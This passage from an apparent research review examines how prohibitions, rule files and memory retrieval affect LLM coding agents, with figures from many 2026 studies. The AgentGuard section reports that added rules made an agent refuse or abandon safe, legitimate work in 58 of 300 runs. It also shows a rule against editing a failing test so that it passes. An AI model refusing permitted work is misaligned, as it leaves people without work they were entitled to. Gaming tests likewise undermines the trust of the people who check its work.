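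Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction, for example by banning a whole category ("do not mention any cities") or by describing the word indirectly. The paper doesn't test these wordings, and at best they would help with priming. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) give a reason to doubt even that in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, then told the model to avoid the concept. The classifiers detected it more strongly than when the prompt didn't involve the concept at all, even when the model kept the word out of its answer. The same happened when the instruction described the concept without naming it. In the later layers, though, the signal at the end of the prompt faded, whereas it stayed strong when the prompt simply mentioned the concept. A concept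 can also be detectable without affecting the answer.

Rana's test is harder in one respect than following most preventive rules, because the forbidden word is usually the only good answer and a model that obeys has to say something worse. The rule about dates leaves the agent other formats that are just as natural. Rana also warns that larger models, other training methods and longer answers may give different results.

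### Larger models

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on short texts with one to twelve rules, and used a program to check every rule. The models obeyed a rule to avoid a certain word 98 percent of the time when it was the only rule, and 90 percent of the time on average across all numbers of rules. For a rule to include certain words, the figures were 98 and 80 percent.

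A forbidden word is much easier to avoid in an essay than in Rana's one-word answers, because an essay offers many other ways to say the same thing. But the result shows that prohibitions aren't inherently weak instructions, and for a coding agent they can even be the rules that help. What the model has to keep track of seems to matter more. Models followed a ban on a fairly common letter only 47 percent of the time when it was the only rule, probably in part because they read text as tokens and not as letters. When Vasileva gave models two contradictory rules, they followed a ban on digits over a rule that required numbers, but they included a required word despite a ban on one of its letters.

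A model that obeys each rule most of the time can still often break at least one when there are many. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were almost independent, so the chance of obeying all the rules is roughly the product of the chances of obeying each one. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, satisfied every rule in fewer than half of the texts once there were seven rules.

Long sessions can also weaken a prohibition, but again the effect depends on the rule. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that some models followed "never use bullet points" less reliably as a session went on, while most other prohibitions, such as a ban on the word "however", held.

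Recent models do much worse when the negation is inside a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked open and closed models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the answers were the same as without the "not", which in this example means Madrid. This is compatible with Vasileva's 98 percent because the tasks differ. A question about what is not the capital closely resembles a very common question, and nothing else in the prompt indicates that the usual answer is wrong. An instruction to avoid a named word is explicit, and developers train models on instructions like it.

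Yoon and colleagues also found that when the negation works, certain parts of the network suppress the original answer while others promote one the model favours from the same category, such as Paris. Forbidding one option therefore leaves the choice among the others to the model's defaults. For the shop's agent, "never write dates day-first" could lead to a month-first date, such as 03-25-2026, which the refund tool would also reject.

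### Enforcing a ban during writing

A harness can block a model from writing certain words or alter its internal state, instead of relying on it to follow instructions. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) compared these methods with plain instructions using Taboo, a party game in which a player helps others guess a word by describing it without using five forbidden words. The tests used 194 Italian cards and two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

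The first method lists the forbidden words in the prompt. The second sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, either for the whole description or only when the model completes a forbidden word. In the latter case, the model goes back and tries another word. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, ideally one per concept. It finds the feature for each forbidden word and pushes the model's internal state away from it, without mentioning the words in the prompt.

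They measured the quality of a description by having another copy of Gemma guess. A guess counts if the start of the right word is among the ten tokens it considers most likely. These are the results with Gemma as the player:

| Method | Descriptions that obey the rules (%) | Right word among ten likeliest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words given | 34.0 | 24.7 |
| Forbidden in the prompt | 91.2 | 11.3 |
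| Tokens blocked throughout | 98.5 | 17.5 |
| Tokens blocked at a violation | 96.4 | 17.0 |
| Concepts suppressed inside the model | 55.7 | 21.1 |

Descriptions inevitably lose some quality without the forbidden words, which are the best clues, but the instruction reduced quality more than blocking did. The researchers suggest that a model told to avoid words becomes too cautious and writes vague descriptions, while a blocked model has to find a more precise paraphrase. Eight human players also guessed worst from the descriptions written under an instruction, but unlike Gemma, they guessed best from the blocked ones. They guessed 38 percent of the words from blocked descriptions (24 of 63), 31 percent with suppressed concepts (9 of 29) and 23 percent with an instruction (15 of 64). With so few cards, these differences could be due to chance. When people wrote the descriptions, other people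 guessed at least 85 percent of the words.

Each enforced method also had drawbacks that these scores don't show. Blocking throughout can forbid far more than intended. One card listed the phrase "per la miseria", an exclamation, so the program blocked all 2,171 tokens related to the Italian words for "for" and "the". Blocking also changed which mistake the model made. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning gave away the word to be guessed in 17.5 percent of blocked descriptions, compared with 3.1 percent when the prompt listed the forbidden words. Similarly, the model in Gumaan's test wrote a variant of the tool call that the harness had blocked. When concepts were suppressed, 13 of the 29 descriptions that people saw drifted into another language, and one described semolina as a bump on the skin.

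The suppression method gives some evidence that, for Gemma, the benefit of listing the forbidden words in the prompt outweighs the risk of priming the model to use them. With this method, Gemma never saw the words, yet it used them in many more descriptions than when the prompt listed them.

GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction in 97.4 percent of descriptions when it could reason first and in 72.2 percent when it couldn't. Reasoning lets a model draft a description, compare it with the list and change it before answering. But reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because only the reasoning runs used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have occurred. In common software, the penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, so it may have suppressed the forbidden words directly.

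### Rules against a model's habits

Preventive rules for agents rarely forbid a single word. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) tested the kind of rules programmers give coding models, such as which libraries to avoid. Each of twelve programming tasks came with six rules, two of them chosen to go against what a model would probably write by default. A program checked the code. Models followed the other four rules 99.8 percent of the time and the two that went against their defaults 90.5 percent of the time.

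The lower average comes mostly from two tasks about web pages. In one, the rule was to keep all styling in CSS Modules, which are separate files. Models broke it in 17 of 21 runs, usually by writing the styling into the page's own code. In the other, the rule forbade that habit, and models broke it in 19 of 21 runs. These two rules account for 36 of the 46 failures on rules against habits. The first rule was partly unfair, because another rule in the same task required everything in a single file.

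Tang then tested eight more prohibitions on one model, Claude Opus, using tasks without web styling. The model followed seven of them in every run. It broke the eighth, a ban on `urllib`, in all nine runs. `urllib` is a part of Python's standard library for working with web addresses. The model fetched pages another way, as the rule required, but still used `urllib` to split the addresses into their parts. It may have done so out of habit, or it may have treated the ban as covering only the fetching of pages.

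These results fit Rana's curve, since the model almost always ignored a few rules and almost always obeyed the rest, depending on how strong the habit was. The fit is only rough, because Tang didn't measure the strength of each habit in advance. Rewording the rules made no measurable difference. Models followed 97.0 percent of rules written in full sentences and 97.2 percent of rules shortened to tags.

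Tang recommends turning a rule such as "do not use Y, use Z instead" into explicit steps for doing Z, but didn't test this. Tang also suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". The experiments don't isolate that difference, and the rule about CSS Modules failed in 17 of 21 runs even though it specified what to use. Naming an alternative at least makes clear what the agent should do instead. For example, once the shop's agent has found the format that works, "write the year first in refund requests" rules out both the day-first and the month-first date.

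## What standing lists of rules do to coding agents

Many programmers give their coding agent no memory beyond a text file of rules in the project folder. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a file called `CLAUDE.md`, and several other agents read one called `AGENTS.md`. The AGENTS.md project counts more than 60,000 public projects with such a file. The harness puts the whole file into the context at the start of every session, whether or not the rules apply to the task. A rule that a programmer wrote after a botched database change is in the prompt when the agent is only correcting a spelling mistake.

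Many of these rules are memories of past failures. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*. Forty-eight said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake, and 77 gave correcting its errors as a reason for changing the file. In the open-source projects the researchers also examined, programmers who corrected an error usually added a new prohibition without changing the old rules.

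But corrections made up only 32 of the 511 rule changes in those projects. Most changes extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember corrections better because errors are frustrating. However, the survey counted developers and the project data counted changes, so both figures could be right if developers made about one correction for every fifteen other changes.

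Code also followed rules more closely after they were changed, with average compliance across 160 rules rising from 49 percent to 72 percent. This doesn't show that the rules caused the improvement, because a programmer may write a rule together with the code that follows it. Compliance was highest, at 76 percent, in the commit (saved set of changes) that changed the rule, and had fallen to about 65 percent four commits later.

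### Random rules and chosen rules

In a controlled test reported in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. (This is not the Zhang team that studied the rewriting of lessons.) The benchmark contains 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and for each one the agent has to write a change that passes the project's tests.

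Rules can't make a difference on a task that the agent always solves or never solves. The researchers therefore ran all 500 tasks three times without rules and kept the 58 that the agent had solved once or twice. They then ran each of these 58 tasks once with no rules and once with each of seven lists:

| Rules in the file | Tasks solved (of 58) | Solved only with the rules | Solved only without them |
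|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | | |
| Three random files from GitHub | 37 | 12 | 4 |
| The researchers' own selection of good practices | 37 | 14 | 6 |
| Popular files | 35 | 18 | 12 |
| Rules for another kind of programming | 34 | 15 | 10 |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 33 | 11 | 7 |
| The popular files with their sentences shuffled | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| Original `CLAUDE.md` files, not reformatted | 33 | 15 | 11 |

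Random rules did as well as chosen ones, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the content of the rules matters little and that having any instructions makes the agent work more carefully.

The rules may not have helped. None of the seven lists was significantly better than no rules. The researchers rely instead on the fact that all seven scored higher, which would happen by chance with a probability of (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 percent. That calculation assumes seven independent comparisons, but all seven lists are compared with the same baseline run, which solved 29 of 58 tasks. In a later experiment on the same tasks, the agent without rules solved 35, or 60.3 percent. Two of the lists solved two more tasks than that, one solved the same number and four solved fewer. The baseline of 29 may have been low by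 chance.

Selecting the tasks also magnified the effect. Eight more tasks out of 58 is a gain of 13.8 percentage points, but the gain over the whole benchmark would be 1.6 points if the rules changed nothing on the other 442 tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. With a test that rejects some correct solutions, an agent could pass on one run and fail on the next with an equally good change. The screening kept tasks with mixed results, so some of the 58 may have tests like this.

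The number of rules made no clear difference either. Zhang and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 rules, with three random draws for each number. Average success stayed between 59 and 67 percent, and was 66.7 percent with 50 rules. With a single rule, success differed by up to 17 points between draws, so the choice of rule, or luck, mattered more than the length of the list.

This is consistent with Vasileva's finding that models rarely obey many rules at once, because an agent can fix a bug while breaking half the rules in its file. Much longer lists could still do harm, like the 919 lessons that ruined the financial agent's answers.

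### Prohibitions against directives

The paper's title comes from another experiment, on 35 tasks. The researchers wrote 18 rules, 13 of them directives ("do this") and 5 prohibitions. With all 18 in the file, the agent solved 23 tasks. They then removed one rule at a time. Removing any of these seven changed the result by two tasks or more:

| Rule removed | Kind | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
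| Do not refactor unrelated code | Prohibition | −7 |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | −3 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | −2 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | +3 |
| Handle edge cases | Directive | +4 |
| Read the existing tests | Directive | +5 |
| Follow the existing code style | Directive | +5 |

The three rules that helped were all prohibitions, and the four that hurt were all directives. Zhang and colleagues recommend telling a capable agent what not to do and being wary of telling it what to do.

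The evidence for this is thin. Seven rules met the researchers' cut-off of 5 percentage points, and the three that helped were the three prohibitions. If the kind of rule made no difference, the probability of this split would be 1 in 35 (p = 0.029). But the result depends on the cut-off, and one task is worth 2.9 points. With a cut-off of 7 points, "do not modify unrelated files" no longer counts, and the probability rises to 1 in 15. At 10 points, only one prohibition and three directives remain, and it is 1 in 4. The rules still sort perfectly by kind at each cut-off, but with fewer rules, chance is more likely to produce that pattern. A test that uses all 18 rules without a cut-off gives p ≈ 0.13.

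Only "do not refactor unrelated code" had a statistically significant effect by itself. Without it, the agent failed seven tasks that it had solved with the rule, and solved no new ones. If the rule had no effect, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 1.6 percent. But the researchers ran 18 such tests, and the probability that at least one of 18 useless rules would appear this effective by chance is as high as 25 percent.

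Some of the paper's other results also count against the claim. In a comparison of five lists of ten rules, the agent solved two fewer tasks with safety rules, the category that contains prohibitions, than with rules about tools and procedures, such as "if tests fail, investigate the root cause". When the researchers tested each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent usually solves, "do not install new dependencies" was one of the three rules that broke the most tasks, with four each.

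Even that is probably due to chance. Without any rules, the agent failed 2 of the 17 tasks on a rerun. If every task has the same 12 percent chance of failing on each run, about 11 of 18 rules with no effect would appear to break two or more tasks, and two or three would appear to break four. The actual numbers were 14 and 3.

The removal test also measures a rule's value only within one list. The agent did no better with that list than with an empty file, since it solved 24 to 26 of the same 35 tasks in later runs without rules. "Do not refactor unrelated code" may therefore help mainly by cancelling out another rule, such as the one about code style, which could prompt an agent to tidy up code it doesn't need to touch. The researchers saw this happen with one pair of rules, where the agent solved six fewer tasks with one rule alone but no fewer with both.

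### Files that agents follow without solving more

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested coding agents on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from well-known Python projects. These projects have no rule files, so each agent wrote its own context file using the recommended command. The second was CTXBENCH, a benchmark they built from 138 tasks in 12 less-known projects whose developers had already written such files. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a smaller open model, once on each task and setting.

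| Change compared with no file | Success rate (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, file written by the agent | −0.5 | +20% |
| CTXBENCH, file written by the agent | −2 | +23% |
| CTXBENCH, file written by developers | +2.4 | +19% |

None of the three changes in success is statistically significant. Some papers cite the study as showing that context files reduce success, which is how an earlier version summarized its results. The current version supports only the weaker conclusion that the files don't generally help. The files developers wrote did do better than those the agents wrote (p = 0.038).

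The increase in cost is clear for the agent-written files, though another study associates an `AGENTS.md` file with shorter runs and 17 percent fewer tokens. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, the increase varied widely between models. On CTXBENCH, running GPT-5.2 cost about 40 to 50 percent more with a file, and running GPT-5.1 mini cost 6 to 11 percent more.

The agents acted on the context files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a context file, they also ran more tests, searched and read more of the project, and used more reasoning tokens. But they took about as many steps to reach the files that the real fix changed as they did without a context file, even though most context files contain an overview of the project. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because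 it searched for the context file and reread it when the text was already in its prompt.

So the agents did the extra work, but it rarely determined whether they fixed the bug. This plausibly explains why directives such as "read the existing tests" would bring little benefit to an agent that already tends to read them. But rules can have benefits that the success rate doesn't measure. A rule to use `uv` can spare a team trouble without making more tests pass, and Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend context files for conventions that an agent couldn't guess from the code.

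### How often agents follow the rules

An agent that follows a rule at the start of a session may break it later. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this by telling agents to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which a program can check exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in about two thirds of its functions when given the rule, while agents without the rule wrote it in none of 1,669 functions.

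The file's length and layout hardly affected compliance, which was 60 percent with a file of 25 lines and 64 percent with 500 lines. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom made no significant difference, nor did adding a second file that contradicted the rule.

Compliance fell as the session went on. With each additional function, the odds of following the rule were 5.6 percent lower on average. The odds are the probability of following the rule divided by the probability of breaking it. An agent that starts at 70 percent has odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and after ten more functions these fall to

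2.33 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.31

which corresponds to 57 percent.

McMillan found the decline in an unplanned analysis, and it varied widely between tasks and kinds of file. It was absent in one of the three longer tasks and steep in another, where the agent built a dashboard. For one kind of file in that task, compliance fell from 98 percent in the first three functions to 14 percent after the fifteenth, but it stayed high for other kinds. Agents that broke the rule usually first did so at about the fourth function, and they still followed it in 55 percent of the functions after that.

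Gamage saw some prohibitions weaken over long sessions. McMillan's rule is a directive and it weakened too, so the problem isn't confined to prohibitions.

A study of real projects suggests a different pattern, in which agents usually follow a rule either every time or never. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 projects, together with the context file in force at the time. A language model extracted instructions from the files and wrote a small program to check each one against the commits. Of the 2,053 instructions with at least one relevant commit, agents followed 54 percent in every relevant commit, 37 percent in none, and 8 percent in some.

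Part of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and with a single commit the result can only be 0 or 100 percent. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86 percent were still at one extreme or the other.

Errors in the checking programs are harder to exclude. A researcher inspected 94 of them and found that only 71 percent checked what the instruction required. A common mistake was to treat an example in the rule, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which makes a commit fail even if it follows the rule. Many other programs counted a commit as compliant whenever they found nothing to check. The researchers filtered out commits that had no bearing on a rule, but any they missed would count as compliant. The first error would add to the "never" group and the second to the "always" group, so the true split is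 probably less extreme.

The pattern still agrees with Tang's experiments, in which models nearly always broke a few rules that went against their habits and obeyed almost all the others. A programmer who adds a rule after a mistake may therefore gain little by repeating the rule or moving it up the file. An agent that breaks the rule the first few times will probably keep breaking it.

### Forbidden words and forbidden detours

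In Rana's experiment, naming a forbidden word sometimes made the model more likely to use it, but in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, the only rule with a sizeable benefit was a prohibition. Both results may be right, because the two prohibitions affect the task differently.

Rana's model could usually obey only by giving a worse answer, but a coding agent that obeys "do not refactor unrelated code" can still fix the bug. The rule prevents unneeded changes, which can break a test and can't help pass one. Obeying it also takes no extra work, unlike "read the existing tests", which adds steps to every task.

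No experiment has tested this interpretation. The coding evidence is also weak enough that the benefit may not exist. SWE-bench favours such a rule, because its tasks need only a narrow fix and improving other code earns no credit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that rewards broader changes might not show the same advantage.

An experiment to test this interpretation would vary a rule's target and its wording separately. Some rules would target a detour, and others the agent's usual method for the task. Each rule would be written both as a prohibition and as a directive, for instance "do not refactor unrelated code" and "change only the lines that the fix requires". If the interpretation is right, the target should matter more than the wording. The researchers would also have to count how often the agent takes the detour without any rule, because a ban on something the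 agent never does can't help. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 points when the success rate is near 50 percent would take about 400 runs per condition, compared with the 35 behind the removal test.

Zhang and colleagues' list already contains a pair of this kind, because the directive "make minimal, targeted changes" requires much the same thing as the ban on refactoring. The agent solved one fewer task when the directive was removed and seven fewer when the ban was removed, but this difference is too likely to be luck to suggest that wording matters.

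### Rules with conditions and alternatives

If a prohibition helps by closing off a detour, it should be precise about when the action is a detour. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, derive rules of this type from failures of coding agents. Each rule has five fields, shown here with one of their examples and with the refund request:

| Field | A failing test | The refund tool (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
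| When | The task is to fix the code, and a test reveals the bug | The agent is about to send a date to the refund tool |
| DoNot | Change the test so that it passes | Write the day first |
| Unless | The task is to correct the test | The tool's description asks for that order |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again | Write the year first. If the tool rejects that too, pass the request to a member of staff |
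| ApplyAt | Changing and checking the project | Each call to the refund tool |

The short rule "never write dates day-first" caused three problems, which "When" and "Instead" fix here. "When" limits the ban to the refund tool, so the agent can still book a courier with a day-first date. "Instead" steers the agent away from the month-first date, which the refund tool would also reject, and gives it something to do if its guess about the format is wrong, so that it doesn't just apologise and close the conversation.

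Dai and Wang merged the lessons from 461 documented failures into 15 rules. They combined two rules only if both covered the same decision under equivalent conditions and recommended the same response. The agent first identifies the type of work, such as running commands or editing files, and then loads only the rules for it into the prompt.

They tested the rules on 100 other tasks, three times each, using Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Every task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a command that doesn't exist.

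| Percent of 300 runs | No rules | With the 15 rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one improper action | 69.0 | 26.7 |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0 | 62.7 |
| All legitimate work done | 49.0 | 42.0 |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0 | 19.3 |
| Everything right | 21.7 | 35.0 |

The rules clearly changed the agent's behaviour and raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5 percent. They also made the agent too cautious: in 58 of the 300 runs, it refused or dropped work that was safe and possible, which it never did without the rules. Every test task had a trap, so the rules probably helped more here than they would in ordinary work.

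The experiment didn't test the form of the rules separately. A comparison with the same 15 prohibitions, each cut to one short sentence, would show whether "Unless" and "Instead" make a difference, and a list of random rules would show how much of the effect comes from having any rules at all. The reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements.

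### Rules as automatic checks

Dai and Wang's rules are still text, which the agent may overlook or forget late in a session. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the rules in an `AGENTS.md` file into programs that check what the agent does. A language model first rewrites each rule to make sense by itself. For example, "Use pytest", under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", becomes a rule about backend tests only. A coding agent then writes a check for each rule.

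The type of check depends on the rule. For a rule about commands, a small program blocks a forbidden command before it runs. For a rule about code style, a check searches the structure of the code, and for a rule about which parts of a project may use which others, it examines the links between files. When a rule calls for judgement, a language model reviews the code and can only warn the agent. After a violation, the agent sees which rule it broke and where, so the reminder arrives when it is needed, however long the session has lasted.

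Sharma tested this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5.2. All three versions of the agent had the rules in the prompt. One received no feedback, one received comments from a language model reviewer, and one received the results of the checks, with at most five rounds of feedback.

| | Final code breaks no rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| With a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
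| With automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased towards ContextCov, because the agent used its checks to correct the work that the same checks later graded. The checks are also sometimes wrong. People who reviewed a sample of 384 violations the checks reported in existing code agreed with 83 percent of them.

The figures for solved tasks don't have this problem, because the benchmark's own tests decide them. Compared with the agent that had only the prompt, the agent with checks solved 22 tasks the other failed and failed 9 the other solved (p = 0.031). The reviewing model gained 23 tasks and lost 25, which is what an extra round of random variation would look like. The checks gained about as many tasks as the reviewer, so their advantage came from losing fewer. Without a rerun baseline, it is hard to know how much of either number is due to chance.

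When a rule is ambiguous, Sharma's checks enforce a strict reading of it. For example, the rule "Use pnpm", which names one program for installing JavaScript packages, becomes a check that blocks three competing programs everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that a developer can correct an overly strict check, whereas violations that slip through accumulate unnoticed.

That is reasonable while a developer is around to correct it. In the shop, a strict check for "never write dates day-first" would reject every correct courier booking, and the agent couldn't ignore the check as it might ignore a sentence in its prompt. With a rule in AgentGuard's form, the check could depend on which tool the agent is calling, but nobody has yet tested the two methods together.

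## How similarity between memory and task decides help or harm

A large store of memories, unlike a rule file, depends on retrieval, usually by similarity to the current task. A memory that is more similar to the task is more likely to apply, but the model is also more likely to follow it even when it doesn't apply.

### Similar tasks get similar answers

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely agents follow what they retrieve. The three agents studied ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and the third identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. Each agent stores its past tasks and outputs, then retrieves one to four similar past tasks and their outputs as examples for a new task.

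For every task, the researchers measured how similar the new task was to the retrieved one (input similarity) and how similar the agent's new output was to the stored one (output similarity). For the hospital agent, input similarity is the cosine between the vectors of the two questions, and output similarity comes from a program that detects copied code. The two similarities rose together for all three agents, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. They describe the correlation as strong but present it as curves, without a coefficient.

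These curves are weak evidence of copying because they plot running averages over all tasks so far. As the store grows, it contains closer matches, so the average input similarity tends to rise, and it will correlate with anything else that rises. Similar tasks also have similar correct answers. If a doctor asks for one patient's age and then another's, the correct code is nearly the same both times, whether or not the agent copies.

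An experiment with altered memories is more convincing. When researchers gave the driving agent a fixed set of stored paths with random noise added, its performance dropped within 500 tasks, so the stored paths clearly influenced the ones it planned.

### What to store and what to delete

If agents imitate what they retrieve, a large store of poor examples should be worse than a small store of good ones. Xiong and colleagues started each agent with 100 to 180 examples and compared four policies for adding more:

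| Percent of tasks solved | Hospital records | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 |
| Store every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| Store attempts that a language model judges good | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| Store attempts that match the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new. For the agent that detects attacks, all four policies scored between 60.0 and 63.3 percent in an early version of the paper. The published scores are much further apart, at 71.5 percent with nothing new stored, 59.9 percent with every attempt stored and 85.4 percent with only correct attempts stored. Ida (2026) reproduces the published scores in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a talk for a Japanese workshop.

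The published version also compares judges of different quality. The driving agent solved 36.9 percent of its tasks with the weakest judge and 47.4 percent with one trained on 300 labeled examples. The agents in this study store their outputs, so a failure that the judge mistakes for a success becomes an example to imitate. The judge's accuracy mattered much less for ReasoningBank, perhaps because that system stores advice instead.

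Errors can then spread, because the agent copies part of a bad path, stores the result, and later copies from that. To measure this, the researchers ran each policy a second time with the same retrieved tasks but with correct reference paths in place of the agent's own. The gap between the two versions grew when the agent stored everything or relied on the weak judge. When the agent stored only correct attempts, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks it did slightly better with its own paths than with the reference paths. Ida suggests that the reference paths, which people drove, may not be the best possible.

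Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. The most successful rule judges each record by how well the agent does on later tasks that retrieve it. For the hospital agent, it deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it more than five times and succeeded on at most 70 percent of those tasks. This raised the hospital agent's success rate from 38.9 to 42.7 percent and the attack detector's from 63.3 to 67.7. When a language model judged success, the same kind of rule lowered the driving agent's rate from 37.0 to 34.0 percent and the attack detector's from 60.7 to 53.1.

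Many of the deleted records had matched the new tasks about as well as the records that were kept, but the agent's outputs resembled the deleted records much less than the kept ones. Similarity between the tasks had not shown which records would be good examples.

A record's success rate is an imperfect measure too. A record that the agent retrieves only for hard tasks gets a low score even if it helps. A useless record can get a high score if the agent retrieves it alongside a useful one. In a simulation in *When to Forget* (2026), such a record scored 0.77, almost the same as the useful record it appeared with, while an outdated record dropped to 0.17. The driving agent avoids the second problem by retrieving only one record at a time, but the hospital agent retrieves four.

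### Similar memories and useful memories

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, avoided both problems by running the agent with and without each memory. Their memories are pieces of the agent's history, such as an earlier observation or a failed action. The agent worked on the household chores of ALFWorld, where a program can restore the exact situation and run it again. The usefulness of a memory m is

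U = V(s, S ∪ {m}) − V(s, S)

Here s is the situation, S is the set of other memories in the prompt, and V is the reward the agent goes on to earn.

In 1,041 such comparisons, 86.9 percent of the memories made no difference. The rank correlation between a memory's similarity to the situation and its usefulness was −0.011, where 1 means the two rank the memories in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Because so many memories tied at zero usefulness, even a perfect predictor could have reached only about 0.6, so the coefficient slightly understates how well similarity predicts usefulness. But a predictor that Guo and colleagues trained on similarity alone also did no better than chance.

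Memories were about six times as useful after a failure as in other situations (0.176 against 0.029). This fits with inserting advice only after an error, as *Agent Memory Distillation* does with tool calls.

MemCredit shortlists memories by similarity, then chooses among them by predicted usefulness. With room for 500 tokens of history, the agent solved 116 of 134 tasks, compared with 88 when it chose memories by the words they shared with the situation. It also repeated failed actions less often (16.4 percent, compared with 38.5 percent). With 750 tokens, the lead shrank to 121 tasks against 109. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, choosing by shared words was marginally better. Careful selection may matter less when the model is strong enough to ignore unhelpful memories.

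*Jetriever* (2026) notes that similarity search is still hard to beat when the decisive memory shares words or names with the question. It fails when the two are related in some other way. For example, a user's remark "I'm allergic to nuts" should affect the answer to a later request for a snack recipe, but the remark and the request have no words in common. Newer systems such as *UpliftMem* (2026) therefore learn to retrieve memories by how much they improve results compared with running without them.

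### Memories that were right when written

A retrieved memory can also do harm even when it is correct. In *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied stored answers that were correct at the time. (This is not the Tang who tested rules for coding models.) They use "over-reliance" to mean that the model follows such a memory when only part of it applies to the new question.

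They turned three existing benchmarks into pairs of a stored question and a new one:

- RippleEdits is about facts that change. The memory contains the statement that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, the question which country his club is based in, and the answer, France. In the new question he plays for Inter Miami.
- CounterLogic consists of arguments, some with absurd premises. The memory contains the judgement that "all metals are liquid at room temperature, iron is a metal, so iron is liquid" is a valid argument. The new question is whether the conclusion is true.
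- CLADDER is about cause and effect. In the memory, scurvy is more common among people who eat citrus (72 percent against 41), and the answer to whether citrus raises the risk is yes. The new question gives the rates that would result from making people eat citrus or not (38 percent against 41), so the answer is no.

In aligned cases the stored answer is still right, and in divergent cases it is wrong. The researchers tested two models with four memory systems that differ in how they store and link memories. These are the results on RippleEdits:

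| Percent correct | Qwen3.8-27B, aligned | Qwen3.8-27B, divergent | GPT-5.6 Luna, aligned | GPT-5.6 Luna, divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.0 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| Mem0 | 85.3 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 62.2 |
| A-Mem | 82.6 | 61.2 | 83.7 | 60.8 |
| MemGPT | 80.9 | 65.7 | 82.4 | 65.5 |
| Graphiti | 87.4 | 58.3 | 88.0 | 57.8 |

Every system helped in the aligned cases and hurt in the divergent ones. Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of linked facts, helped and hurt the most, and MemGPT helped and hurt the least. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a similar pattern, in which memory improved reasoning overall but made agents more likely to act on misleading correlations in the stored memories.

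With Mem0, Qwen changed 11.6 percent of the divergent answers from right to wrong and 2.9 percent from wrong to right. By Lee and colleagues' definitions, that is a regression of 16 percent (11.6 of 71.3) and a gain of 10 percent (2.9 of 28.7). The researchers didn't measure a rerun baseline, but chance alone would change about as many answers in each direction, so the difference of 8.7 points is a fair estimate of the harm.

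These figures also indicate how often a memory has to fit before it is worth inserting. With Mem0 and Qwen, a memory adds 17.3 points when it fits and costs 8.7 when it doesn't. If a share p of the retrieved memories fits, the average effect is

17.3 × p − 8.7 × (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 8.7 / 26.0, or about one third. For Graphiti, the share would have to be above 40 percent.

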